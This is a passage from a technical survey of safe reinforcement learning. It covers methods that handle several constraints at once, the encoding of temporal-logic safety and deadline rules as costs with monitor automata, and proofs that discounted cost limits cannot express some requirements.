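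In a harder task, Cassie had to walk to a series of goals among eight hazards, with limits on speed, contact with hazards and energy in addition to the original three. SDAC's repair step failed on this task. At the start of training, the costs for balance and height were about thirty times their limits, but SDAC gave almost no weight to the constraints that most needed repair. It gave large weights to constraints with weak gradients, such as energy, where they had little effect.

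Lim and Yoo explain that the program tries to reduce all the constraints without considering how badly each one is violated. SDAC's cap on the required reductions probably contributes to this. The cap keeps a badly violated constraint from dominating, but it also means that a constraint at thirty times its limit requires no more reduction, relative to what one step can achieve, than a constraint that one step would narrowly fail to satisfy.

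The other problem is numerical. Suppose the collision risk again changes by $x_1$, but the charge risk changes by $-0.99x_1 + 0.14x_2$, so the two are almost exactly opposed. The program's answer is roughly $(-1, -14)$, and after shortening, each risk falls by only 0.07. If a small estimation error turns 0.14 into −0.14, the answer becomes $(-1, 14)$, which points in nearly the opposite direction. A better solver cannot fix this. Lim and Yoo used a modern solver on the full program, and it flagged only 2 of about 24,900 updates as inaccurate, yet repairs improved only partly.

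LOCU first discards the constraints that no step within the trust region could break and those whose gradients are close to zero. It then expresses the remaining gradients in perpendicular coordinates, in which the trust region is a ball. For a repair, it searches for a direction that lowers every broken constraint without breaking any of the others. In the original two-parameter example, this gives the same direction as SDAC, $(-1, -2)$. In general, however, LOCU tries to lower the broken constraints by equal amounts in their own units, so measuring charge in smaller units would change the direction.

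LOCU did best on the six-constraint task. A standard solver working in LOCU's coordinates came closest, though it still violated some constraints, and Lim and Yoo conclude that other algorithms could adopt the coordinates. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the coordinates, because the full and reduced programs also treated satisfied constraints differently during repairs. In exact arithmetic, the new coordinates alone would not change the solution, so some of the benefit must come from discarding constraints and using a different repair rule.

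On simpler tasks, in which a simulated vehicle had to follow a circle, Lim and Yoo tightened the limits or added near-duplicates of existing constraints. LOCU met all the limits in both cases and lost about 21% of its return. The other methods lost 26–49% under tighter limits and 13–32% with near-duplicates, and often broke limits. LOCU is not guaranteed to reach a global optimum, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of constraints. The three-constraint robot tasks came from the SRCPO paper, but these comparisons did not include SRCPO, so they do not show how well its search for thresholds handles six limits.

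Both SDAC and LOCU ignore the reward while they repair constraints. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows how this can hurt learning when the cost limit is zero. In its example, one action leads to a state where the agent can either earn a reward or incur a cost. The best policy is to go there and take the rewarded action. CPO's repair step makes the agent less likely to go there at all, and later updates never raise that probability above its starting value.

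Each SB-TRPO update must achieve a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward, with no separate repair phase. On the navigation task PointGoal2, SB-TRPO had an average return of 2.4, compared with −1.5 for CPO, but only 68% of its episodes were free of any cost, compared with 86% for CPO. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

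Wagner and colleagues' rule is for a single cost and does not carry over directly to several. In the two-parameter example, a step can lower either risk by 1 but cannot lower both by more than 0.45, so no step achieves 75% of the largest reduction for each. Research on gradient conflicts has largely treated conflicts among safety constraints separately from conflicts between safety and reward. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes methods for the two, and its own method addresses conflicts between safety and reward. A robot that must do a job within six limits faces both kinds of conflict in the same update.

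## Temporal-logic requirements that a cost can express

The costs so far depend on what the robot is doing at a single step, such as hitting a shelf or standing in the staff aisle. Some safety rules depend on the order of events. For example, a robot that has handled chemicals should not handle food before being washed, and a robot that receives an alarm should stop soon afterwards. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for writing such rules. A limit on expected cost can express many of these rules exactly if the robot's state includes a small record of what has already happened.

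### Requirements as formulas

An LTL formula combines *propositions*, which are statements that are true or false at each step. For the robot, "aisle" is true whenever it is in the staff aisle, and "dock" whenever it is at its charging dock. Besides the usual "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "not" ($\lnot$) and "if-then" ($\to$), the language has operators for time:

| Operator | Requirement | Formula |
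|---|---|---|
| Next | The robot is at the dock one step from now | $\bigcirc\,\text{dock}$ |
| Always | The robot never enters the staff aisle | $\Box\,\lnot\text{aisle}$ |
| Eventually | The robot reaches the dock at some point | $\Diamond\,\text{dock}$ |
| Until | The staff leave at some point, and the robot stays out of the aisle until then | $\lnot\text{aisle}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{clear}$ |

A run satisfies $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ if $\psi$ holds at some step $j$ and $\varphi$ holds at every step before $j$. *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) takes only "next" and "until" as basic temporal operators. "Eventually $\varphi$" is short for $\text{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and "always $\varphi$" for $\lnot\Diamond\lnot\varphi$. Operators can be nested. For example, $\Box(\text{aisle} \to \bigcirc\lnot\text{aisle})$ allows the robot into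 the aisle for only one step at a time. A *weak until*, $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi$, also accepts runs in which $\psi$ never holds, as long as $\varphi$ holds throughout.

Whether a cost can express a formula depends largely on whether finitely many steps of a run can show that the formula is violated or satisfied. "Never enter the aisle" is a *safety property*, a requirement whose violation is always visible after finitely many steps. Once the robot has entered the aisle, nothing it does later can undo the violation, and the run up to that point is a *bad prefix*. "Eventually reach the dock" is a *co-safety property*, a requirement whose fulfilment is always visible after finitely many steps. The until formula in the table is also a co-safety property. Its violation may never become visible, since the staff might stay in the aisle forever.

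The requirement "return to the dock again and again", $\Box\Diamond\,\text{dock}$, is a *recurrence property*. After any finite number of steps, the robot may still satisfy or violate it, so a one-time cost would not be correct at any step.

These definitions apply to endless runs, whereas most training episodes end. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore evaluate formulas only over the steps of an episode. "Always" then means at every step of the episode, and "eventually" means before it ends.

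### Charging only the first violation

A cost of 1 at every step in the aisle expresses $\Box\,\lnot\text{aisle}$ without any memory, because a run satisfies the formula exactly when its total cost is zero. If the operator tolerates some failures, however, a limit on the expected total cost restricts the average number of steps in the aisle rather than the probability of entering it. As Section 2 showed, a robot that enters in 2% of runs and stays for ten steps each time has an expected total cost of 0.2.

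One extra bit of memory turns this count into a probability by charging only the first violation, the idea that Cordiano and colleagues use. Let $v_t$ be 0 until the robot first enters the aisle and 1 afterwards, and charge the robot only if it is in the aisle while $v_t = 0$. Its total cost is then either 0 or 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathbf{1}(s_t \in U,\; v_t = 0)\Big] = P(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t).$$

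For the same robot, this gives exactly 0.02. The joint chance constraint is now an ordinary CMDP limit on a state space twice as large. This limit still gives the robot no reason to leave the aisle once inside, so an operator who also cares about the time spent there can impose two limits, such as a 2% chance of entering and an average of 0.05 steps in the aisle.

Replacing the expectation with CVaR adds little for a cost of this kind. If the probability of a violation is $p$, the CVaR is $\min(1, p/\delta)$, so a CVaR limit below 1 is equivalent to a limit on $p$.

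### When the same action can be right or wrong

The rule about chemicals is

$$\Box\big(\text{chemicals} \to (\lnot\text{food}\;\mathsf{W}\;\text{washed})\big).$$

No cost that depends only on the current state and action can express it. Suppose the robot stands at a bench for two steps and at each step handles either food, at a cost of $x$, or chemicals, at a cost of $y$. Its state at the bench is the same each time. Handling food twice is allowed, and so is handling chemicals twice, so a limit $d$ on the total cost must satisfy $(1+\gamma)x \le d$ and $(1+\gamma)y \le d$. Handling chemicals first and food second is forbidden, but it costs

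$$y + \gamma x \;\le\; (1+\gamma)\max(x,y) \;\le\; d.$$

The forbidden run therefore also meets the limit. The argument holds with or without discounting, and adding more cost signals does not help, because the same argument applies to each one.

*Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) gives an even simpler example, in which two consecutive left moves, or two consecutive right moves, are unsafe. Whether a left move is acceptable depends entirely on the previous move. The paper handles such rules with an automaton that has an extra state to flag violations.

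A *monitor automaton* of this kind is a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment and records just enough of the past. The rule about chemicals needs three states:

| Current monitor state | After handling chemicals | After washing | After handling food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Contaminated | Clean | Clean |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | Clean | Violated (cost 1) |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

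Any other event leaves the monitor where it is. The agent learns on the *product* of the environment and the monitor, whose states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an environment state and a monitor state. Let $\ell(s,a)$ be the set of propositions that hold at a step, and $\Delta$ the monitor's transition rule. The product moves from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ with probability

$$P^\otimes\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \Delta(q,\ell(s,a)),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

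The monitor is deterministic. The cost is 1 on the transition into the violated state and 0 everywhere else, so the expected undiscounted total cost is the probability that the robot ever breaks the rule. Outside the kitchen, the robot can now learn to turn back to the washing station if it is contaminated and carry on if it is clean.

The violated state serves the same purpose as the extra bit for the aisle. If the designer removes it and has the robot stay in the contaminated state after handling food, the cost counts every violation. The monitor then has only two states, but the limit on the cost applies to the average number of violations.

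The monitor is unnecessary if the environment's state already contains the relevant history, for instance because the robot has a contamination sensor. Whether a cost can express a rule therefore depends on both the rule and how the designer has defined the state.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the general result that the probability of satisfying a *regular* safety property is 1 minus the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the product. A safety property is regular if a finite automaton can recognise its bad prefixes, and every safety property written in LTL is regular. The paper also notes that a policy without access to the monitor's state may be unable to reach the required probability, or may earn less reward than it could with that access.

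### Deadlines

A deadline needs a monitor that counts. "Stop within five steps of an alarm" is

$$\Box\big(\text{alarm} \to \Diamond^{\le 5}\,\text{stop}\big),$$

where $\Diamond^{\le 5}\,\text{stop}$ is short for "stop now, or at the next step, or at one of the four after that". The monitor starts in an idle state. If an alarm sounds and the robot does not stop at once, the monitor moves to "five steps left", then counts down by one at each step. Stopping returns it to idle. If the robot fails to stop when one step is left, the monitor moves to the violated state, at a cost of 1.

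This makes seven states: idle, five for the countdown, and violated. A second alarm during the countdown must not restart the clock, because the deadline for the first alarm still applies. If the robot stops in time for the first alarm, it has also met the deadline for the second.

The number of monitor states grows with the deadline. Goodall and Belardinelli used a similar rule in the video game Seaquest, requiring a submarine that has picked up a diver to surface within 30 steps. Their automaton has 31 states. Without a deadline, the rule "stop at some point after every alarm" would not be a safety property, because the robot could always stop later.

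### Why late violations look cheap

As Section 2 showed, the expected cost no longer gives the probability of a violation once costs are discounted. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 adds only $0.99^{200} \approx 0.134$ to the cost. The agent can therefore reduce its cost by delaying a violation. Delaying one from step 100 to step 300 lowers its cost from 0.37 to 0.05, although the chemicals contaminate the food either way.

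The simplest remedy is to discount the reward but not the violation cost. Since a run can incur this cost only once, its total stays finite even if the run never ends. Many learning algorithms rely on discounting to converge, however. Goodall and Belardinelli use *eventual discounting*, which starts only once the agent is in an unsafe state. The agent pays 1 at every step from then on, so every violating run has the same total,

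$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

whenever the violation happens. At γ = 0.99 the total is 100, and a 1% limit on the probability becomes a limit of 1 on the expected cost.

A designer whose software applies ordinary discounting to all costs can tighten the limit instead. If no violation can happen after step $T$, each one adds at least $\gamma^T$ to the discounted cost, so a limit of $\delta\gamma^T$ keeps the probability of a violation at or below δ. For $T = 200$ and δ = 0.01, that limit is 0.00134, which is very strict on early violations. If a robot's violations all happened at the first step, it could break the rule in only 0.134% of runs.

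### Requiring the robot to achieve something

Co-safety properties call for the reverse arrangement. "Pick up a parcel and later deliver it" is $\Diamond(\text{pickup} \land \Diamond\,\text{delivery})$. Its monitor moves from "waiting" to "carrying" to "done" and gives a one-time reward of 1 on the last transition. This reward is separate from the ordinary reward that the agent maximises. If $G$ is its total over a run, then $\mathbb{E}[G]$ is the probability of fulfilling the requirement, and the constraint is a lower limit,

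$$\mathbb{E}[G] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

If the software accepts only upper limits on costs, the designer can assign a cost of 1 at the end of every episode in which the monitor has not reached "done", and limit the expected value of this cost to δ.

Discounting makes the constraint conservative. A late delivery counts for less than 1, so the discounted reward never exceeds the probability of success. But discounting can also make the constraint impossible to meet. If the robot needs at least 200 steps to deliver a parcel, its discounted reward is at most 0.134, and no policy can satisfy a lower limit of 0.9.

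Many tasks, such as "reach the dock and never enter the aisle", combine the two classes. The operator can use a separate monitor for each part, for example to require at least a 95% chance of reaching the dock and at most a 1% chance of entering the aisle. To set a single probability for both parts together, the operator can give the agent the one-time reward at the end of the episode only if both parts hold.

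### Several formulas at once

With several formulas, the product contains one monitor for each, and their numbers of states multiply. The aisle rule needs two states, the chemical rule three and the alarm rule seven, so there are 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 combinations. An environment with 10,000 states becomes a product with 420,000.

For separate limits, each monitor has its own cost, incurred when that monitor enters its violated state. The operator might allow a 1% chance of entering the aisle, a 0.1% chance of contaminating food and a 2% chance of missing an alarm. These are ordinary limits on expected costs, so the results of Section 5 apply, including the zero duality gap if some policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its limit.

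A joint limit needs only one cost, incurred when any monitor first reaches its violated state. After that, nothing the robot does can change whether the run has failed, so a single violated state can replace all the combinations that contain one. That leaves 1 × 2 × 6 = 12 combinations without a violation, plus the shared violated state, for a total of 13. The reduction is much larger for ten rules of the form "never enter this area", which require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 monitor states under separate limits but only two under a joint limit.

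For safety properties with monitors, a joint limit is exact and has the smaller product, although Section 3 described joint limits as the harder kind, which engineers often split with the union bound. However, a joint limit gives the operator no control over which rule the robot breaks. A joint limit of 2% would allow the robot to contaminate food with a probability of 2%.

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds the costs with fixed weights, $c = \sum_i w_i c^{(i)}$, and compares the total with one combined budget, $d = \sum_i w_i d_i$, using a single multiplier. If three rules have equal weights and a budget of 1% each, the robot can contaminate food in 3% of runs as long as it never breaks the other two. *The Logical Options Framework* (2021) has a separate automaton for safety, with costs that depend on its state and on the safety propositions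 that currently hold. These costs can also reflect how serious a violation is.

Hasanbeig and colleagues note that translating even a single LTL formula into one common type of deterministic automaton can, in the worst case, produce a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length. They add that the learner does not have to build the product of the environment and the automaton in advance. It can update the monitor from the propositions it observes, so it stores only the combinations of states it encounters.

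### Learning under temporal requirements

Belzner and Wirsing, whose method first appeared in 2020, calculate a cost for the whole run. For "always φ", this is the number of steps that violate φ. For "φ until ψ", it is the number of steps that violate φ before ψ first holds, plus 1 if ψ does not hold in time. Either cost is zero exactly when the run satisfies the formula, so the constraint limits the probability that the cost is above zero. The learner still benefits from the count because it measures how badly a run failed.

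They also require a minimum confidence that the policy meets the limit. They compute this confidence with *Bayesian model checking*, which treats each episode as a success or a failure and updates a probability distribution over the true success rate. Suppose the required success rate is 85% and the required confidence is 98%. If all success rates are equally likely at first, 23 successes in a row leave the confidence just below 98%, and the 24th raises it above. Until the confidence reaches 98%, the learner only tries to reduce the cost. As the confidence rises further, the reward gains weight, and at 99% reward and cost count equally.

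Belzner and Wirsing tested this on an agent that had to follow a randomly moving particle and could come too close at most once in one version and at most four times in another. The share of successful episodes settled slightly above the required 85%. A variant that used the raw success rate without a measure of confidence was more cautious than necessary and earned less reward. The agent could not see how many times it had already come too close, so it lacked the record of past cost that Section 4 showed to be useful. Belzner and Wirsing did not prove convergence and used only one constraint, though they expect the extension to several to be straightforward.

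The 2018 method of Hasanbeig and colleagues, *logically constrained reinforcement learning*, makes the formula the entire objective. The agent receives a reward only when the automaton reaches a state that it still needs to visit. On maps with a slippery floor, the method's estimates of the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula matched those of PRISM, a program that calculates such probabilities from a complete model. In the game Pacman, the agent found a stable winning policy after almost 20,000 episodes, while ordinary learning with a reward for winning produced only occasional wins. An operator who would accept a 95% chance of compliance in return for more deliveries cannot express that trade-off in this method.

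The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) added a filter that blocks actions that look too risky over the next few steps. In Pacman, the share of training episodes that ended in failure fell from 52.69% to 10.77%. On a map with a narrow bridge, it fell from 36.48% to zero, but the researchers chose the risk threshold and viewing distance to suit that map.

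In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021) guarantee that every training episode, including the first, satisfies a temporal-logic constraint with at least a required probability. Their formulas have explicit deadlines. For example, a simulated drone had 20 steps to reach a pickup point, 20 more to deliver and another 20 to return to base. It earned reward by flying over areas worth monitoring.

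The guarantee relies on a lower bound. Suppose the drone is $d$ moves from completing the task with $k$ steps left, and each move goes wrong with probability at most ε. A wrong move sets it back by at most one step, so it can afford $\lfloor (k-d)/2 \rfloor$ of them. Its chance of finishing is at least

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor (k-d)/2 \rfloor} \binom{k}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{k-i}.$$

For $d = 4$ and ε = 0.1, the bound is 96% with eight steps left, 89% with six and 66% with four. The drone may explore only if the bound would stay above the required probability even after the worst outcome of its next move. Otherwise it heads straight for completion.

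With a requirement of 70%, the drone completed its task in 85.3% of 400,000 training episodes. An agent that learned from a reward for completing the task, with no such guarantee, succeeded in only 35.8%. The drone exceeded 70% because the bound is pessimistic, which also lowers the reward. In another test, assuming an error rate of 0.2 when the true rate was 0.1 raised the success rate from 83.9% to 99.0% but lowered the average reward from 193.9 to 130.6. The method also has to include time in the state, so with 62 time steps, the 154 states in the product of map and automaton became 9,548.

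Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, a follow-up with two of the same researchers, avoid this growth by using two separate policies. The agent computes the first before training, from the product of map and automaton, to complete the task as reliably as possible. It learns the second, which only maximises reward, on the map alone. Before each episode, the agent chooses the reliable policy with probability

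$$\min\Big(1,\; \frac{p_{\text{required}}}{p_{\text{low}}}\Big),$$

where $p_{\text{low}}$ is a cautious estimate of how often that policy succeeds. If the requirement is 70% and the estimate is 95%, the agent uses the reliable policy in 74% of episodes. The guarantee now holds only with high confidence, because it depends on the estimate.

In tests with 1,000 episodes, the success rate stayed close to the required level and the agent earned more reward than with the 2021 method, which had a much larger state space to learn in so few episodes. But the agent meets the requirement by ignoring the delivery in about a quarter of its runs. Schmid and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their delivery robot.

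In October 2026, Goodall and Belardinelli compared their action filter with logically constrained learning and several CMDP methods on small tasks with safety automata. The filter reached the required probability of safety in almost every task, while the safety of the other methods varied more from task to task. They also tested a neural-network version on Seaquest with a three-part requirement: the submarine must not surface without a diver, run out of oxygen or be hit. A single five-state automaton covers all three parts, so this is a joint limit. The filter earned more reward than the competing methods, with few violations. An unconstrained agent also rarely broke this requirement, because obeying it is mostly good play, so a second rule, about surfacing within 30 steps, was the harder test. The filter again earned the most reward, with a low rate of violations.

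## Temporal-logic requirements that a cost limit cannot express

No limit on a discounted total cost can express the recurrence property $\Box\Diamond\,\text{dock}$, which requires the robot to return to its dock infinitely often. This is true for any choice of costs and any amount of monitor memory.

### Why a discounted total misses the distant future

Suppose there were a suitable cost signal, so that a run returns to the dock forever exactly when its discounted total is at most $d$. Consider a run in which the robot never docks. It breaks the requirement, so its total must exceed $d$ by some margin $m$. If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, all the steps from step $H$ onwards can together add at most

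$$\frac{\gamma^H c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c_{\max} = 1$, this is about 0.0043 for $H = 1000$, while the total cost of a run can be as high as 100. If $H is large enough to make this amount smaller than $m$, we can change the run from step $H$ onward so that the robot docks every ten steps. The new run meets the requirement, but its total cost differs from the old one by less than $m$, so it is still above $d$ and the run violates the limit.

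A lower limit on a discounted reward fails for the same reason. An automaton doesn't help either, because the argument holds even when the cost of a step depends on everything that happened before it.

The argument works because no finite part of a run can show whether a recurrence property holds. But a single entry is enough to violate "never enter the staff aisle", so a discounted cost of 1 for the first entry, with a limit of exactly zero, expresses that requirement. Problems arise when the operator tolerates a few violations.

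### A jump at probability zero

Imagine that the robot waits in a corridor and moves on to the dock with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. The chance that it is still waiting after $t$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which shrinks to zero for every positive $\varepsilon$. The robot therefore reaches the dock with certainty if $\varepsilon$ is above 0, and never if $\varepsilon$ is 0. A discounted reward of 1 for arriving has the expected value

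$$\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^t\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} = \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| ε | Chance of ever reaching the dock | Discounted reward, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0098 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.497 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the robot needs 10,000 steps on average, and its discounted reward is almost the same as if it never went. If it must pass through the corridor before every visit, the probability that it keeps returning forever jumps in the same way.

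This also shows that no limit on a discounted total cost can express "reach the dock with probability at least 0.9". Every positive $\varepsilon$ satisfies that requirement, but $\varepsilon = 0$ does not. A discounted total changes continuously as $\varepsilon$ falls to 0, so if every positive $\varepsilon$ meets a limit, $\varepsilon = 0$ meets it too. The same is true of any combination of such limits.

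A discounted cost limit that allows some risk of failure can admit a robot that is certain to fail. Suppose the first entry to the aisle costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. One robot enters at step 0 in 1% of runs and never in the rest, so its expected cost is 0.01. Another has a 0.0001 chance of entering at each later step. It is certain to enter eventually, but its expected discounted cost is only about 0.0098, so any limit that admits the first robot also admits the second.

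Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 only shifts the problem to smaller values of $\varepsilon$. At $\gamma = 0.999999$, a robot with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ earns 0.99, but one with $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ earns 0.0099. A designer who knew $\varepsilon$ could choose $\gamma$ to suit it, but in reinforcement learning the transition probabilities are usually unknown.

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) show in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that the right reward can depend on the environment's transition probabilities. In their example, an agent should reach a goal without touching a bad state. A "bump" action always passes through a bad state once and then reaches the goal. A "gamble" action gets stuck in a bad state forever with probability $p$, and otherwise reaches the goal without touching one. The gamble is better at every $p$ below 1, because only the gamble can satisfy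 the requirement. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and a reward of 1 at the goal, any penalty above 0.16 per step in a bad state makes the agent choose the gamble at $p = 0.1$. At $p = 0.3$, no penalty does, because the gamble's expected discounted penalty is larger than the bump's.

One bit of memory, recording whether the agent has touched a bad state, solves that example. If the agent earns the goal reward only when it has touched none, it prefers the gamble at every $p$ below 1. Memory is not enough for "eventually reach the dock". *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no discounted *reward machine* (a reward function with an automaton's memory) has the right optimal policies for this requirement under all transition probabilities.

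In warehouse terms, the proof compares a direct route to the dock with a route into a waiting room. If the robot can never leave the waiting room, the machine must give the direct route more reward, by some margin. If the robot instead has a tiny chance of moving from the waiting room to the dock at each step, and the direct route occasionally fails, the waiting room becomes the better choice because it eventually leads to the dock with certainty. But the discounted rewards have hardly changed, so the direct route still earns more. The proof holds even for rewards that depend on the entire history, and a similar proof covers safety properties.

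Some methods translate LTL into discounted rewards. Alur and colleagues describe one with two discount factors, one for the automaton's accepting states and another for the rest. It yields an optimal policy for the formula if the factors are close enough to 1, but how close they must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

### What undiscounted totals and long-run averages rescue

Removing the discount solves both the corridor and aisle problems because, as the previous section showed, a one-time cost or reward then gives the exact probability of a safety or co-safety property.

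A limit on an expected total cannot express the requirement that a robot return to its dock infinitely often. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for each visit, its expected total is infinite whether it keeps returning in every run or does so in only 1% of runs and breaks down in the rest. Assigning a cost to each step away from the dock also fails, because a robot that keeps leaving to work and coming back accumulates infinite cost. A finite limit would therefore force it to stay at the dock from some point on.

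A *long-run average* divides the total by the number of steps and lets that number grow:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\Big].$$

If the monitor gives a reward of 1 at every step after the robot first reaches the dock, the long-run average reward is 1 if the robot ever gets there and 0 otherwise. The expected average is then the probability of reaching the dock. Alur and colleagues use this construction for reachability and reverse it for safety.

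The average share of time a robot spends at its dock does not show whether it meets a requirement to keep returning forever. A robot that docks at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on returns infinitely often, but its share of time at the dock goes to zero. A higher average can also come from a robot that sometimes fails the requirement. Suppose one robot docks at every second step in 90% of runs and never in the rest, while another docks every 100 steps in all runs. The first averages 0.45 and the second 0.01, but only the second always meets the requirement.

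A reward machine could store the last 100 steps and give the full reward if they include a visit to the dock. That would fix this comparison, but it would fail for a robot that docks every 100,000 steps. Alur and colleagues prove that no finite reward machine works in every environment if its only input is whether the robot is at the dock.

Earlier work left open whether a machine could succeed if it also observed the environment's states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can, for every LTL formula and without knowing the transition probabilities. An optimal policy can eventually settle into a set of states, with one fixed action in each, where it stays forever and keeps meeting the requirement, so the machine gives an average reward of 1 only to runs that commit to such a pattern.

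The machine's memory is essential. In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a car that visits once has the same long-run average as one that never visits, because a single visit has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps.

Under this theorem, any policy that maximises the average also maximises the probability of meeting the formula, but the average and the probability may differ for other policies. A robot might keep returning to the dock forever without committing to one of the machine's patterns, and its policy could then violate a limit on the average. This matters for a constraint because the operator needs to know which policies are acceptable as well as which one is best.

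The table shows how far each kind of total gets when the agent has a suitable monitor and the operator wants to limit the probability of failure:

| Requirement | Discounted total | Undiscounted total | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dock within 100 steps | Exact, if the reward grows to offset the discount | Exact | Exact |
| Never enter the aisle | Exact only if no failures are allowed | Exact | Exact |
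| Eventually reach the dock | Not exact | Exact | Exact |
| Return to the dock forever | Not exact | Not exact | Finds optimal policies |

### Why risk measures do not help

CVaR gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so it might seem better suited to a requirement that the robot must not break. But a yes-or-no requirement has only one kind of bad outcome. Let $F$ be 1 if a run breaks the requirement, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. Its CVaR is $\min(1, p/\delta)$, as the previous section noted, because failures make up a share $p/\delta$ of the worst runs until they fill the tail completely. At δ = 0.1, a CVaR limit of 0.2 means exactly that $p$ may not exceed 2%. An operator could have written the 2% directly. The other measures from the first two sections behave in the same way:

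| Measure of $F$ | Formula | $p$ = 2% | $p$ = 5% | $p$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $p$ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| VaR, δ = 0.1 | 0 if $p \le \delta$, otherwise 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR, δ = 0.1 | $\min(1, p/\delta)$ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Power-shaped spectral, δ = 0.1 | $1-(1-p)^{1/\delta}$ | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Entropic, η = 1 | $\ln(1-p+pe)$ | 0.034 | 0.082 | 0.295 |

All of these measures depend only on the distribution of $F$, which $p$ determines completely. None of them falls as $p$ rises, so a limit on any of them is equivalent to a limit on $p$. In the corridor example, the CVaR of never reaching the dock jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as $\varepsilon$ is positive, exactly as the probability does.

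Risk measures become useful again if the designer replaces the yes-or-no outcome with a graded one, such as the number of steps until the robot docks. A CVaR limit on that number distinguishes a robot that is occasionally a little late from one that is occasionally very late. However, this limit is a different requirement from the original one, and it rejects some robots that do keep returning to the dock forever.

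Distant steps also have little effect on the CVaR of a discounted total. If the steps after step 1000 can change the total of any run by at most 0.0043, they can change the CVaR of the total by at most that amount.

The general reason is that discounted totals, with or without an automaton, are uniformly continuous, while some temporal-logic requirements are not. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, call an objective *uniformly continuous* if, for every tolerance, there is some number of steps $H$ such that any two runs with the same first $H$ steps have values within that tolerance. For a discounted total with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the first 917 steps are enough. A yes-or-no property takes only the values 0 and 1, so two runs within a tolerance of one half must have the same value.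 In an environment with finitely many states and actions, such a property is therefore uniformly continuous only if its value is always determined within some fixed number of steps. "Eventually reach the dock" is not uniformly continuous because it has no deadline, unlike "reach the dock within 100 steps".

### Requirements on what could happen

Some requirements are not about single runs at all. An operator may want the robot to have at least a 90% chance of recovering within ten steps, wherever it is. Such a requirement concerns the probability of recovery from every state the robot can reach:

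$$P_\pi\big(\Diamond^{\le 10}\,\text{recovered} \mid s\big) \ge 0.9 \quad \text{for every reachable state } s.$$

A single run cannot show whether a robot is likely to recover from a given state, because the robot may succeed or fail there by chance. Linear temporal logic (LTL) cannot express a requirement on that likelihood, since an LTL formula is true or false of a single run. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) can, because its formulas may contain probabilities that apply at each state.

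A limit on the share of runs with a failed recovery is a poor substitute for the operator's requirement. A robot that gets permanently stuck in a lift shaft in one run out of 1,000 violates the requirement, even though 99.9% of its runs may be free of failures. A robot that always has a 10% chance of failing to recover meets the requirement, but it fails in far more runs.

A cleverer cost doesn't solve this. Suppose that a fault leaves the robot in bay A or bay B with equal probability, and that three robots differ only in how often they fail to recover there:

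| Robot | Failure rate in bay A | Failure rate in bay B | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Weak in A | 20% | 0% | No |
| Weak in B | 0% | 20% | No |

The even robot's runs are distributed as if an operator tossed a coin before each run to choose one of the weak robots. For any cost, its mean is therefore halfway between theirs, so a limit on the mean that rejects both weak robots also rejects the even one. The same is true of a CVaR limit, because a mixture's CVaR is never below the average of the separate CVaRs.

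Several cost limits together can express a requirement that a single limit cannot. For bay A, the designer can add 1 to the cost for a failed recovery and subtract 0.1 for each visit. If the robot visits the bay with probability $v$ and fails on a visit with probability $x$, the expected cost is $v(x - 0.1)$. Limiting this to zero keeps the failure rate in bay A at or below 10%, unless the robot never goes there. (If the robot visits the bay at most once per run, adding 0.1 to every run's cost and to the limit makes the cost non-negative.) A second limit does the same for bay B.

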